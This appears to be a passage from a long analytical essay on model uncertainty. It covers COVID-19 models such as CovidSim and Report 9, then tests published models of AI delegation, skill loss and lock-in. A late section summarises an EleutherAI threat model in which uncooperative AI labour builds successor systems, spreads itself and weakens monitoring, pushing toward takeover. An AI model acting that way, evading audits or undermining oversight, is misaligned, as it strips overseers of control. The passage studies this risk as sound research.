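| Cut in community contacts under general distancing | 75% | None |
| Time for imported infections to double | 5 days | None |
| Unprompted changes in behaviour | None | None |

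The last assumption is the least realistic, and Ferguson and colleagues called it unlikely themselves. They also left out economic and ethical costs.

The report fed into policy unusually directly. In its press release *COVID-19*, Imperial College London said the team's data were "informing current UK government policy". According to the University of Cambridge, people have cited the model as one of the main reasons lockdown followed soon after.

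### Which conclusions had room for error

The do-nothing projection hardly needed a detailed simulation. In the simplest epidemic model, where everyone mixes evenly, the fraction z of people who are eventually infected satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−R0·z)

With R0 at 2.4, a basic SIR model has 88% of people eventually infected, while CovidSim, which represents households and schools, gave 81%. The projected number of deaths depended much more on the share of infected people who die, which Ferguson and colleagues put between 0.4% and 1.4%, than on this difference between the models. If deaths rise in proportion to that share, the projection of 510,000 deaths ranges from about 230,000 to 790,000.

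The finding that mitigation would overwhelm hospitals had much more room for error. Peak demand was projected at eight times capacity, so there would have been enough beds only if patients needed critical care about one eighth as often as assumed. The planners' previous estimate of that need was half the new one, which would still have put peak demand at four times capacity. That revision alone therefore can't explain the change of strategy in mid-March, and Ferguson and colleagues also mention that the health service had become more certain about its limits.

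The ranking of strategies was also fairly robust. Across four values of R0, five thresholds for switching distancing on and three packages of measures, suppression led to between 5,600 and 120,000 deaths over two years. All 60 results were below the 250,000 deaths under mitigation, but the highest was more than twenty times the lowest.

Ferguson and colleagues also described their suppression policies as robust to uncertainty in R0, but their results support this only for some packages. If R0 was 2.0, the package without school closures needed 3,300 to 3,800 critical care beds at its peak, well below the limit of about 5,000. If R0 was 10% higher, at 2.2, the same package needed at least 7,300.

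In the same simulation, adding school closures to other measures can reduce or increase deaths, depending on what is assumed to happen after the third month. When distancing switches on and off with hospital admissions, adding closures cuts deaths from 87,000 to 13,000 (with R0 at 2.4 and distancing starting at 100 critical care cases a week). When closures are added to the best three-month mitigation package, deaths rise from about 260,000 to about 360,000, because the stricter package leaves fewer people immune and more fall ill after the measures end.

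The choice of policies to simulate also mattered, because sensitivity analysis can't identify the best policy if that policy isn't simulated. Imperial College London's *Summary indicative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs)* (2020), dated two weeks before Report 9, compared combinations of five measures: stopping mass gatherings, closing schools, home isolation, household quarantine and distancing for older people. It did not include distancing for the whole population, which became the core of the later recommendation.

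### The dispute over the code

Imperial did not immediately publish the code behind Report 9. When a version came out, software engineers called it "horrible" and "a buggy mess", according to Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020).

Stephen Eglen of the University of Cambridge then reran the simulation for CODECHECK, a service he co-founded to test whether others can reproduce the computations in scientific papers. His certificate, CODECHECK (2020), appeared in late May. His output files matched those that Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, had generated with the same program. Most of the numbers were within 5% of those published in Report 9, and the trends were the same.

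Eglen ran a rewritten version of CovidSim, so the check doesn't show what the original program did. Another group reproduced the published results exactly with the original code, but only on one cloud computing service and not on a Linux machine.

These checks answered the complaint that sloppy programming might have produced the results, but they did not test the epidemiology. The two-type model would pass the same checks, although nobody has shown that its equation describes an economy.

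### What happened when researchers varied CovidSim's inputs

In February 2021, eleven months after Report 9, a team of computational scientists from the Netherlands, Britain and Poland published the first large uncertainty analysis of CovidSim. They counted 940 input parameters, many of which, such as those for vaccines, played no part in the COVID-19 runs. With advice from the Imperial modellers, they selected 60 that might matter and grouped them into intervention, disease and geography parameters.

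Sampling even 60 parameters thoroughly would take too many runs, so the team used an adaptive method that starts with almost no variation in any input and adds sample points only for the inputs that change the output. Three exploratory rounds reduced the 60 parameters to 19. The team gave each of these a range based on data or expert opinion, treated every value within it as equally likely, and ran CovidSim 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. Both scenarios included general distancing, home isolation, household quarantine and school closures. They differed in R0 and in the weekly number of critical care cases at which distancing and closures switched on and off.

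| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly cases that start and stop the measures | 60 and 15 | 400 and 300 |
| Average relative spread of the inputs | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Average relative spread of projected deaths | 0.610 | 0.387 |
| Amplification | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Variance due to the three main inputs | about 50% | about 67% |

The often-quoted finding that CovidSim magnifies uncertainty "by up to 300%" refers to the amplification of 3.1, which means the relative spread (coefficient of variation) of the output was about three times that of the inputs.

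Some amplification comes from how epidemics grow, not from a fault in the program. An outbreak that doubles ten times grows 1,024-fold, while one that grows 10% faster doubles eleven times in the same period and grows 2,048-fold. An accurate model would therefore magnify a 10% error in the growth rate. The score of 3.1 also depends on which inputs the team included, since it averages over all 19, important or not.

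Report 9 estimated 8,700 total deaths in the stricter scenario. The average over the 3,000 runs was almost double that, and in unlikely but possible cases the total was five or six times higher. The published figure was near the bottom of the range containing the middle 68% of results. Exponential growth helps explain this, because errors in opposite directions don't cancel. An outbreak that doubles 10 times grows 1,024-fold, but if it is equally likely to double 9 or 11 times, its average growth is 1,280-fold.

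Three inputs explained most of the variance, as measured by Sobol' indices: how much distancing reduces contacts outside the home, how soon people with symptoms isolate, and the latent period between infection and becoming infectious. The latent period dominated only briefly, at the start. Interactions among parameters accounted for at most about a fifth of the variance. Geography had little effect, though it accounts for much of the program's detail.

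Even with the widened projections, recorded British deaths lay above most of the simulated distribution in the stricter scenario, and the looser scenario matched them only somewhat better. The simulated epidemic took off too slowly in both. Using real data to estimate the thresholds for switching measures on and off did not improve the match much. The team concluded that modellers also have to account for errors in the model's structure and in the scenario, and added that Ferguson and colleagues had never claimed their settings would match the following months' deaths.

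The slow start suggests that the assumed growth rate was too low. If each case infects 2.4 others after exactly 6.5 days, the average generation time in Report 9, infections double about every five days. If infections in mid-March were really doubling every three days, a two-week delay would have multiplied them by 25 instead of 7, and planners would have had far less time than they believed. Varying R0 between 2.0 and 2.6 could not have revealed this, because by the same rough calculation that range covers only doubling times from 4.7 to 6.5 days.

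The physicists Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) independently reran the model in Edinburgh for *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*. The title of a later version in the *BMJ* refers to the effect of school closures on mortality, which changes direction in Report 9's tables. The rerun also indicated that the epidemic had started earlier than Report 9 assumed. Modellers can retune CovidSim to match recorded deaths more closely, but only once data on deaths are available.

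### Four Dutch exit strategies

Two of the scientists who had analysed CovidSim also worked on a Dutch study that tested whole policies for robustness. *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* (Gugole, Coffeng and colleagues, 2021) examined how the Netherlands could leave its first lockdown without running out of intensive care beds. The team simulated one million people with virsim, an agent-based model simpler than CovidSim. A strategy counted as robust if, in at least 95% of runs, the 30-day average number of intensive care patients never exceeded 109 per million people.

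| Strategy | How it works | Input that mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Flattening the curve | Partial restrictions everywhere | Strength of the restrictions |
| Contact tracing | Find and isolate infected people | Speed of finding them |
| Intermittent lockdown | Alternate lockdown and full opening | Share of people who comply |
| Phased opening | Reopen one region at a time | Compliance and strength of lockdown, about equally |

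None of the four strategies came close to 95%. Contact tracing did best, staying below the limit in nearly half of its 2,000 runs, but it also produced very high peaks more often than flattening the curve or phased opening did. A government that cared most about avoiding the worst case might therefore reject contact tracing, even though it had the best chance of staying below the limit.

Compliance explained at least 30% of the variance in peak patient numbers wherever it was an input, and about 70% under intermittent lockdown. Chance explained less than 5%, though repeat runs with identical settings could differ by a quarter. Varying the properties of the virus, including R0, changed the distributions of results only slightly. Under a strategy of flattening the curve, the simulated hospitals coped only if more than about 85% of people complied and the restrictions cut transmission by roughly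 two thirds.

Researchers found in two quite different simulations that behaviour and policy mattered more than biology. The agreement is suggestive, but the two teams overlapped and both chose input ranges partly by expert judgement. If they give compliance a wide range and the virus's biological parameters a narrow one, compliance will rank first. Gugole and colleagues warn that other distributions could change their ranking of the strategies.

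The finding that none of these policies was robust also applies only to versions with fixed schedules. In virsim, lockdowns began and ended on preset dates, lasting about 40 days each, with openings of about 15 days between them. A real government can monitor its hospitals and change course. For the same reason, Ferguson and colleagues favoured measures triggered by hospital admissions, which they thought were more robust to uncertainty than measures of fixed duration.

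### Fitted curves, ensembles and scenario hubs

Some early forecasters did not simulate transmission. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, at first fitted bell-shaped curves to the deaths recorded so far and extended the curves into the future. This method needs little data, but it relies on the strong assumption that deaths fall as fast as they rose.

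Suppose daily deaths peak at 1,000 and the fitted curve has a standard deviation of ten days. The curve then predicts 135 deaths a day twenty days after the peak, and about 25,000 deaths over the whole wave. If deaths in fact halve only every 30 days after the peak, there are still 630 a day at that point, and about 56,000 in total. Both curves fit the data equally well up to the peak, so estimating the parameters more carefully would not reveal the problem. IHME later added a model of transmission.

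The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub took a different approach. Many teams submitted forecasts every week in one format, for a few weeks ahead, and the organisers combined them into an ensemble. They scored forecasts with interval scores, which penalise both vagueness and error. For an interval meant to contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is

width of the interval + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses it

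and lower is better. Take a 90% interval of 800 to 1,200 deaths and a rival interval of 600 to 1,600. If 1,000 people die, the narrow forecast scores 400 and the wide one 1,000. If 1,500 die, the narrow one scores 6,400 and the wide one still scores 1,000. The narrow forecast comes out ahead over time only if such misses happen less than one time in ten, which is how often a 90% interval should miss.

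The combined forecast was more reliable than most of the individual forecasts in it, because the teams' errors in different directions partly cancelled out. Accuracy fell at longer horizons, and combining models doesn't help when they all miss the same turning point.

The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, also American, produced projections months ahead. Its organisers gave every team the same few scenarios, typically combining two uncertain factors such as vaccine uptake and the spread of a new variant, so that differences between projections came from the models rather than from their assumptions about policy. Such projections are harder to score because an error may come from the model or from the scenario, as when uptake is 60% but the scenarios assumed 50% and 80%. Evaluators can limit the problem by scoring the scenario closest to what happened, but if a variant appears that no scenario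 included, all the scenarios will be wrong.

Both hubs improved on the situation in March 2020 because the teams committed in advance to numbers that anyone could check. Report 9 had nothing comparable, and most of its scenarios never occurred.

### What pressure did

Modellers at first had to pull together "sparse, messy evidence" to estimate what would happen when the virus arrived, according to *Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of an official British account of the pandemic. They did so in days, and Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they had reached their conclusion about British hospital capacity only "in the last few days".

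Choosing defensible input ranges and assembling people who understood both epidemics and uncertainty slowed proper uncertainty analysis more than computing did. Gugole and colleagues ran about 10,000 simulations for one strategy in several hours on a supercomputer. They recommend keeping a dedicated team and computing facility for this work, because nobody can assemble them at short notice.

Under pressure, the report's estimates of 510,000 and 250,000 deaths and its table of suppression results also became a single headline about half a million deaths. The report included caveats, such as that people would probably change their behaviour without orders. Ferguson's comment in the press release that the team was providing "concrete estimates of the scale of the threat" suggested more certainty.

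Nine days after Report 9, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths in the United Kingdom were now unlikely to exceed 20,000 and could be much lower. This was compatible with Report 9's figure of 510,000 deaths, which assumed no response, because the 20,000 figure assumed that restrictions would continue. Report 9 had already projected between 5,600 and 48,000 deaths if all four main suppression measures were used together. Truth or Fiction (2020), a fact-checking site, examined one commentator's account of Ferguson's testimony and found that the news article behind it didn't seem to support her claim.

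The 20,000 figure was closer to a true forecast, since the restrictions it assumed did happen, but it was far too low. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's figures, discussed below, imply about 48,000 deaths in England alone by 1 July 2020. This error is more serious for the modellers than the fact that the projected 510,000 deaths never occurred.

The do-nothing figure of 510,000 deaths can't be checked in the same way, because the warning was meant to prevent that outcome. By mid-July 2021 the United Kingdom had recorded more than 128,500 deaths, according to Dawn's *UK Covid probe faults ‘lack of urgency’ for ‘thousands of deaths’*. That is far below the do-nothing figure but above every suppression result in Report 9. The country had followed none of the simulated policies, so neither comparison shows whether the model was good.

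Looking back with more data doesn't remove the difficulty, because estimating how many lives a policy saved still requires estimating how many people would have died without it. Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* describes a study that fitted a later model to recorded deaths in 11 countries and estimated that the measures had saved about 3.1 million lives. Lund University's *Model used to evaluate lockdowns was flawed* reports that researchers at Lund and elsewhere found fundamental shortcomings in the model and rejected its published conclusions.

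### The modellers' defence and the Inquiry

One submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) defended the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which gave ministers scientific advice, including modelling. It argued that the advice had been "as robust as realistically possible given the urgency and limitations of the data", that nobody had offered a convincing alternative, and that the scientists' role was to advise ministers, who made the decisions.

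Much of this defence is fair. Waiting for a full sensitivity analysis would have meant letting infections grow, and the main argument of Report 9 had an eightfold margin that a better analysis would probably not have removed. The defence is weaker on presentation, because modellers can report a range as quickly as a single number, and Report 9's table already included the uncertainty about the death rate.

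The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report, on political decisions, came out in November 2025. The Inquiry summarised its verdict on the four British governments as "too little, too late" (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). The chair, Heather Hallett, concluded that the lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what governments had done and failed to do. The report also recommended recruiting SAGE's experts openly, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025).

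The report's most quoted number came from modelling. Its summary stated that modelling "has established" that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the real one, would have cut first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000. Hallett herself said, more cautiously, that "the evidence suggests" this.

In a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation objected to the Inquiry's wording. The Inquiry's secretary, Connah (2026), replied that the regulator had not questioned the Inquiry's conclusions. According to Trust the Evidence's *The Covid Inquiry’s Modelling Problem*, a newsletter critical of the Inquiry, he also accepted that "established" was too strong. The newsletter adds that the summary's description of the simulated scenario was also misleading, because the scenario combined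 an earlier lockdown with earlier voluntary changes in behaviour.

A rough calculation shows how much the 48% depends on behaviour. Suppose an earlier lockdown brings the whole first wave forward by seven days, so that every later number is smaller by a factor of that week's growth. The reduction then depends only on how fast infections were doubling that week.

| Doubling time in the final week | Reduction in first-wave deaths | Deaths avoided, out of 48,000 |
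|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 80% | 38,000 |
| 5 days | 62% | 30,000 |
| 7.4 days | 48% | 23,000 |
| 10 days | 38% | 18,000 |

The Inquiry's figure corresponds to a doubling time of just over a week, longer than Report 9 assumed. That makes sense if people were already avoiding one another before the lockdown. The more they did so, the less effect an earlier lockdown would have had.

An earlier lockdown saves lives in the first wave whenever infections are still growing, so the direction of the effect is robust, but its size is not. The claim also covers deaths only up to 1 July 2020, and Ferguson and colleagues had found that the better a temporary suppression works, the larger the later epidemic if no vaccine arrives. An earlier lockdown might therefore have only postponed some of the 23,000 deaths, although vaccines did arrive within a year.

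### Lessons for models without data

COVID-19 modellers worked under better conditions than anyone who models the loss of human influence. They knew the basic mechanism of contagion, had studied earlier epidemics and received new data every day. Even when researchers varied 19 inputs together, the ranges of predicted deaths missed the recorded deaths. A range produced by varying the parameters of a delegation model is therefore best read as a minimum for the real uncertainty.

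Errors in COVID-19 forecasts also showed up quickly. A forecast that assumed infections double every five days, when they really double every three, would be too low by a factor of more than three after two weeks. In the two-type model with k and m at zero, suppose the human share starts at 90% and the growth gap is assumed to be 2% a year but is really 4%. The predicted share after two years would be 89.6%, and the true share would be 89.3%. No survey could detect that difference, so a delegation modeller has to look for quantities that move faster, such as how often firms that hand a task to AI later take it back.

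The models' comparisons between strategies held up better than their predicted death tolls. For a policy on delegation, this favours reporting which option does better and how wrong the inputs would have to be to reverse the ranking. The eightfold shortage of beds made this possible in March 2020. Such reporting helps only if the list of options is broad enough, which it was not in early March.

The most influential inputs in both simulations described how people respond, and delegation models often hold such responses constant. In the versions of the two-type model where the premium for human control rises as human-run organisations become rare, their share of activity falls from 90% but stops at half or higher instead of continuing to zero. A warning about disempowerment might strengthen that response, and the model would then look wrong because the warning had helped limit the decline.

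It is uncertain whether people would respond this way. In 2020 they could see hospitals filling within weeks, but a human share that falls by a fraction of a point a year gives them much less to react to. A modeller therefore can't assume a response as strong as the one to the pandemic, and should run the model both with and without a response.

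## Testing published models of delegation and disempowerment

People who model delegation lack daily data like those of the pandemic, but they can still change their own models and see which results no longer hold. Three models from 2026 are explicit enough for outsiders to do the same. Two describe a feedback loop in which people who hand work to AI get less practice, and their loss of skill gives them more reason to hand work over. The third describes AI systems that help build their successors. None has a variable for people's influence over society, so connecting them to disempowerment requires a further argument in words.

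### One learner, two outcomes

In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Lingxiao Huang and Nisheeth Vishnoi model a learner who faces a long series of similar tasks and does some of them alone. Let s be the learner's skill, between 0 and 1, p the share of tasks the learner delegates, and a the skill of the AI system on the same scale. With some letters changed, their equations are:

ds/dt = s(1 − s)[(1 − p)(1 − s) − Dps]

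dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

Practice raises skill, and delegation reduces it with strength D. In the second equation, (1 − s)² is the expected loss from working alone and (1 − a)² is the expected loss from using AI, so delegation grows whenever AI does better than the learner would. κ sets how fast the learner's habits respond.

If the share of tasks delegated, p, stays fixed, skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Dp) from any starting point above zero. With D at 2, the paper's default, always delegating a third of tasks leads to a skill of 50%, and delegating half leads to 33%. Once delegation responds to performance, there are two lasting outcomes: full skill with no delegation, and zero skill with complete delegation. The boundary between them passes through the point where skill s equals a and p = (1 − a)/(1 − a + Da). If a is 50%, that point is a skill of 50% and delegation of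 one third. In that case, a learner who starts with 50% skill ends up fully skilled if they start by delegating 30% of tasks, but with no skill if they start by delegating 36%.

Huang and Vishnoi prove that both outcomes exist for every positive D and κ and every a strictly between 0 and 1. This rules out a knife-edge in those three parameters, which sampling alone could not do. They also prove that a better AI system moves the boundary towards lower delegation, so more learners start on the wrong side of it.

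Another of their theorems shows that a learner who starts out less skilled than the AI system gains from using it at first, but eventually does worse than if they had never used it. The gain ends no later than the moment when an unaided learner would have overtaken the AI. By their equations, an unaided learner who starts at 40% skill overtakes an AI system with 50% skill after 0.7 time units, and one with 90% skill after 10.9. (For scale, complete delegation cuts a skill of 80% to 40% in about 1.5 units.) Delegation can therefore look beneficial for much longer when the AI system is better.

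### What the eight variants tested

Huang and Vishnoi changed their assumptions in eight ways. AI performance could vary from task to task, learners could misjudge it, or it could depend on the learner's own skill. AI could improve over time, or teach the learner something during delegation. They also tried different penalties for error, random noise in the delegation habit, and two skills instead of one. They report that every version still has two outcomes separated by a boundary.

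Two of the eight variants, variable performance and misjudgement, could not have come out differently because they keep the same equations and only change the value of a. The earlier paper on delegation and checking by Huang, Vishnoi and Wenyang Xiao had the same weakness. The other six variants rest at least partly on simulations, and the authors changed one assumption at a time.

Some of the six variants change the model's results. If learning from AI answers is as strong as forgetting, the low-skill outcome rises from zero to half the AI system's skill. This outcome is always below the AI system's skill, so the learner keeps delegating. If the quality of AI output depends entirely on the user's skill, the performance gap and the loop both disappear. Another variant replaces the penalty (1 − s)² with (1 − s)^z, where z is at least 1. When z is exactly 1, even fixed delegation produces an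 abrupt split, because skill goes to 100% if the delegation level p is below 1/(1 + D) and to zero if it is above. The gradual relation between fixed delegation and skill therefore depends on the penalty, although each delegation level still has only one outcome.

### Checks the paper leaves out

Every variant keeps the factor p(1 − p), so a learner who delegates everything never tries a task alone again. Adding a little random switching, m(1 − 2p), prevents this. With the default values and m at 0.02, the low outcome becomes 99.1% delegation with a skill of 0.45%, and the high one becomes 2.6% delegation with a skill of 95%. Total loss of skill is therefore a knife-edge result, although the model still has two separate outcomes when a little switching is added. Above m = 0.11, the high-skill outcome disappears because random switching makes skilled learners delegate more than they otherwise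 would, which is enough to start the loop.

Another possible addition to the model is compulsory practice. Suppose a school makes every learner do a fraction f of the tasks alone, or an AI tool makes its users do that fraction of the thinking. Skill in the low outcome becomes f/(f + D(1 − f)), and the low outcome disappears only when this value reaches the AI system's skill, a. With D at 2, learners must do two thirds of all tasks alone if the AI system's skill is 50%, and about 95% if it is 90%. Removing the low outcome therefore takes a lot of compulsory practice, and more as AI improves.

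The high-skill outcome is more fragile. It depends on the assumption, which no variant relaxes, that practice alone eventually makes anyone perfect, and so better than any AI system with a < 1. Suppose instead that practice can raise skill only to a ceiling M. If M is above a, there are still two outcomes. If M is below a, no amount of practice lets the learner catch up with the AI, so delegation rises from every starting point, only the low-skill outcome remains, and the long-run loss in performance disappears. The model therefore applies to tasks at which a well-practised person still beats the AI, and that set can shrink.

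The variant with improving AI comes close to this problem, because a rises towards 1 along an S-shaped curve. Huang and Vishnoi describe the boundary as moving while path dependence remains. Over a long enough time, however, their equations imply that every learner who delegates at all ends with no skill. This happens because delegation never falls to exactly zero, and whatever remains keeps the learner slightly short of perfection. Once AI is closer to perfection than the learner is, delegation starts growing again.

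Delegation grows extremely slowly at first. With the default values and a practically perfect AI system, a learner who delegates 1% of tasks takes about 440 time units to reach 50%, and one who delegates 0.1% takes about 42,000. If complete delegation takes a month to cut a skill of 80% to 40%, these times are roughly 24 years and 2,300 years. "Two outcomes" is a reasonable description of what might happen over a working life, but it is wrong about the end state.

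### A population that can lock itself in

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, model a whole population instead of one learner. Each person either works alone or uses AI, and sometimes copies someone who is doing better. A person with skill s who works alone earns s, scaled so that full skill earns 1. An AI user earns B − cp, where B is the benefit of AI, p is now the share of people who use it, and c sets how much crowding reduces earnings. Crowding reduces earnings because AI-assisted work tends to look alike, so each piece is worth less when many people produce it. People who work alone drift towards full skill at a rate ε, while AI users drift towards a lower level η. People also switch at random at a small rate m.

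If everyone has the average skill, the equations are:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(B − cp − s) + m(1 − 2p)

ds/dt = ε[1 − (1 − η)p − s]

Once skill has settled, the advantage of AI over working alone is B − 1 + Γp, where Γ = 1 − η − c. If Γ is positive, each additional user makes AI relatively more attractive, because the loss of skill outweighs the crowding. Setting dp/dt to zero gives the benefit that would hold adoption steady at p:

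B = 1 − Γp + m(2p − 1)/(p(1 − p))

Two stable levels of adoption can exist at the same B only if this curve slopes downwards somewhere. Its slope is −Γ + m[1/p² + 1/(1 − p)²], and the bracketed term is smallest at p = 1/2, where it equals 8. Lock-in is therefore possible only if Γ is greater than 8m.

With the paper's main values (η = 0, c = 0.25, m = 0.002), Γ is 0.75 and 8m is 0.016, so the condition holds by a wide margin. Two states exist for any B between about 0.33 and 0.92. The model shows hysteresis, because adoption jumps up when B rises past the top of that range and drops back only when B falls below the bottom.

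These equations are closely related to the two-type model. Written for the share of people who work alone, x = 1 − p, the settled version is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − B − Γ + Γx) + m(1 − 2x)

which is the two-type equation with k equal to Γ and random movement in both directions. Frigerio and colleagues thus supply a reason why the premium for human work might be higher where such work is common, namely that people there stay in practice. Their two states are no independent support for the two lasting states of the two-type model, because they come from the same equation.

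### How the two states vanish

The average-skill version contains a convenient falsehood, that people who work alone are no more skilled than everyone else. Frigerio and colleagues removed it by simulating 4,000 agents, each with a skill that depends on that agent's own history. People who work alone then stay more skilled than average, so their earnings fall less as AI spreads, and the loop weakens. The feedback becomes

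Γ = (1 − η)/(1 + ρ) − c

where ρ compares how fast skills change with how fast people change their way of working. When ρ is about 1, the range of B with two states shrinks from 0.33–0.92 to 0.79–0.96, a loss of about 70% of its width. The simulations agree with this corrected formula. At a ρ of about 2.76 the range closes, and every value of B leads to a single level of adoption.

By Frigerio and colleagues' formula, ρ can be calculated from two measurable quantities. It is 0.69 times the time for which a person's choice persists, divided by the half-life of an unpractised skill. Lock-in therefore disappears when people keep to one way of working for about four half-lives. The paper cites research that puts the half-life of cognitive skills at weeks to months. With a half-life of two months, the critical persistence is eight months, and we would need data to tell which side of that a real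 profession is on. The critical ρ also depends on crowding. Raising c from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers it to about 0.9, while lowering c to 0.1 raises it to about 7.6.

Persistent choices weaken lock-in, but they also divide the population into people who have kept nearly all their skill and people who have lost nearly all of it. Frigerio and colleagues ran three simulations with very different values of ρ, choosing parameters for which the theory predicts 40% adoption and an average skill of 60%. At the lowest ρ almost everyone was near the average, and at the highest hardly anyone was near it.

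They also changed the crowding cost from cp to cp^α and showed that the rule "Γ greater than 8m" is specific to linear crowding. With c = 1 and η = 0, the average-skill Γ is zero, and linear crowding rules out lock-in. If the cost instead rises with the square of adoption and B is 0.85, there are again two stable states. The steady-state equation without random switching puts them at 0% and about 82% adoption, with the threshold at 18%. If the cost rises with the square root of adoption, with c = 1.2 and B = 1.28, the states are at about 10% and 100%, with the threshold at 78%. The existence of a tipping point is thus more robust than the condition for it, but the adoption level beyond the threshold depends on the shape of the crowding cost, which nobody has measured for a whole economy.

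The shape of the crowding curve also changes a policy conclusion. If crowding grows linearly with adoption, AI tools that preserve enough of their users' skill remove the lock-in entirely, which requires an η of about 0.73 with the main parameter values and average skills. If crowding grows faster than adoption, Frigerio and colleagues find that for any η below 1, two states are still possible at some positive rate of random switching.

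B stays fixed in their analysis unless they vary it by hand, so they don't test what happens when AI keeps improving. With linear crowding, the range of B with two states always ends below B = 1, the earnings of a fully skilled person. Above that range, near-universal adoption is the only outcome. The single-learner model also has two states only if a practised person beats the AI. The square-root version, with B = 1.28, is an exception because heavy crowding reduces what AI users actually earn.

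Frigerio and colleagues list other simplifications, including a population in which anyone may copy anyone, identical tasks, and skills that always recover with practice. They present the results as consequences of the model's mechanisms, not as forecasts.

### AI labour that builds AI

In 2026 the research group EleutherAI published a model of a different loop. It divides the AI labour used to build new AI systems into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative one. Roughly, labour is uncooperative if a sufficiently thorough later audit would flag the behaviour and the behaviour tends to reproduce itself in successor systems. Each pool propagates itself, and cooperative labour also produces some uncooperative labour by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Monitoring and correction convert some uncooperative labour back into cooperative labour, but uncooperative labour weakens the monitoring.

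With the central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats 10% as the line for high risk, and reports which single changes would bring the share just under it:

| Change from the central estimate | Size needed to get just under 10% |
|---|---|
| Less leakage | Half the estimate |
| Uncooperative systems propagate less effectively than cooperative ones | About 30% less |
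| More effective detection and repair | 3 to 6 times the estimate |

In the other direction, the outcome worsens towards takeover if leakage is higher than estimated, if uncooperative systems find very effective ways to grow, or if evading detection is much easier than detecting misbehaviour. The first two matter more than the third.

A simplified calculation suggests why leakage has such a large effect. Suppose the two pools propagate equally well, and in each period leakage converts a fraction ℓ of cooperative labour while repair converts a fraction r of uncooperative labour back. The uncooperative share u then settles at ℓ/(ℓ + r), which is 25% if r is three times ℓ. Halving the leakage lowers it only to 14%, and tripling the repair instead lowers it to 10%. In EleutherAI's model, halving the leakage lowers the share below 10%. The extra effect probably comes from monitoring, which works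 better when fewer uncooperative systems are undermining it.

EleutherAI calls the 10% threshold somewhat arbitrary. With a threshold of 30%, the central run would count as safe with no change to the model. The comparison between parameters doesn't depend on the threshold, and neither does the finding that changing leakage, which is difficult to measure, by a factor of two moves the result from 25% to below 10%. EleutherAI also samples the uncertain parameters together and plots the spread of trajectories, without presenting any one trajectory as likely.

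The timing varies as well. EleutherAI measures progress by the ratio of AI labour to the human labour that builds AI, with parity at a ratio of one. The median failing run passes a 20% uncooperative share when AI labour is about ten times human labour, around 1.4 years after parity if growth is exponential. The fastest failures pass it at about twice human labour, five months after parity. Both times assume that AI labour doubles every five months, which is an input to the model. If it doubled every ten months, the median failing run would pass 20% after 2.8 years and the fastest after ten months.

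One limitation that EleutherAI states could reverse the result on its own. The calibration treats all AI misbehaviour as self-propagating, which isn't true today, although EleutherAI expects it to become truer. If only a fraction of misbehaviour reproduces itself, the uncooperative pool stays small. Other limitations make the model understate the risk. The model puts all uncooperative labour into one pool, so it misses the possibility that the most effective propagators come to dominate the pool, and EleutherAI thinks such variation could greatly increase the risk. The model also keeps leakage constant over time, which EleutherAI considers unrealistic, and holds the amount of human labour fixed.

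### Models against tests

The table compares the three models on the tests from earlier sections. For the single-learner model, the entries for random switching and improving AI include both the calculations above and the published checks.

| Test | *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* | Frigerio and colleagues | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying parameters | Proof for all positive rates and any AI skill between 0 and 1 | Exact condition, for straight-line crowding | Uncertain inputs sampled together |
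| Varying the equations | Eight variants, two of them equivalent to the original | Curved crowding keeps two states but changes what they are | Main model keeps two lumped pools and constant leakage |
| Making zero terms positive | Missing; two outcomes survive, total skill loss does not | Random switching included | Leakage included |
| Individuals instead of averages | One learner | Two-state range loses about 70% of its width | Pools only |
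| Improving AI | Included; only the low-skill outcome remains in the end | Benefit of AI varied by hand | Growth of AI labour taken as given |
| Speed | Long-run outcome can take centuries | Depends on skill half-lives of weeks to months | Five months to 1.4 years after parity for fastest and median failures |

The single-learner model has the most complete treatment of parameters. Frigerio and colleagues have the most demanding structural check, since they rebuilt their own model and reported how much the result shrank. EleutherAI's conclusion is the most sensitive to a plausible change in a single number.

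### Whether the models agree independently

Frigerio and colleagues mention two more models with the same kind of result. In Krakauer's model, a single user's competence and reliance on a tool change together. In the model by Solé and others, the use of language models spreads through a population. Both have tipping points and hysteresis. Including the two models examined above, four models show some form of lock-in.

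The agreement among the four models is weaker evidence the more assumptions they share, and the two examined here share many. Both assume that skill grows with practice and fades without it, and that people use AI more when it appears to perform better. Frigerio and colleagues say that their skill equation has the same structure as those in other recent models of AI-induced skill loss. In Levins's terms, these shared assumptions are a common core, so the models' agreement is not evidence that the core describes real workers.

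Some evidence supports half of the core, the assumption that delegating to AI erodes skill. Frigerio and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Liu and others in which AI help with mathematics and reading improved people's performance during the task but could reduce their unaided performance afterwards, though they add that such results don't establish lasting losses. The other half, the assumption that people delegate according to the performance they observe, is easier to doubt. Many people use AI because an employer requires it, or avoid it because an employer forbids it, whatever they have observed about its performance. In the single-learner model, that amounts to fixed delegation, which has one outcome. A workplace survey of who decides when to use AI would therefore be a better test of the two models than a fifth model with the same learning equation.

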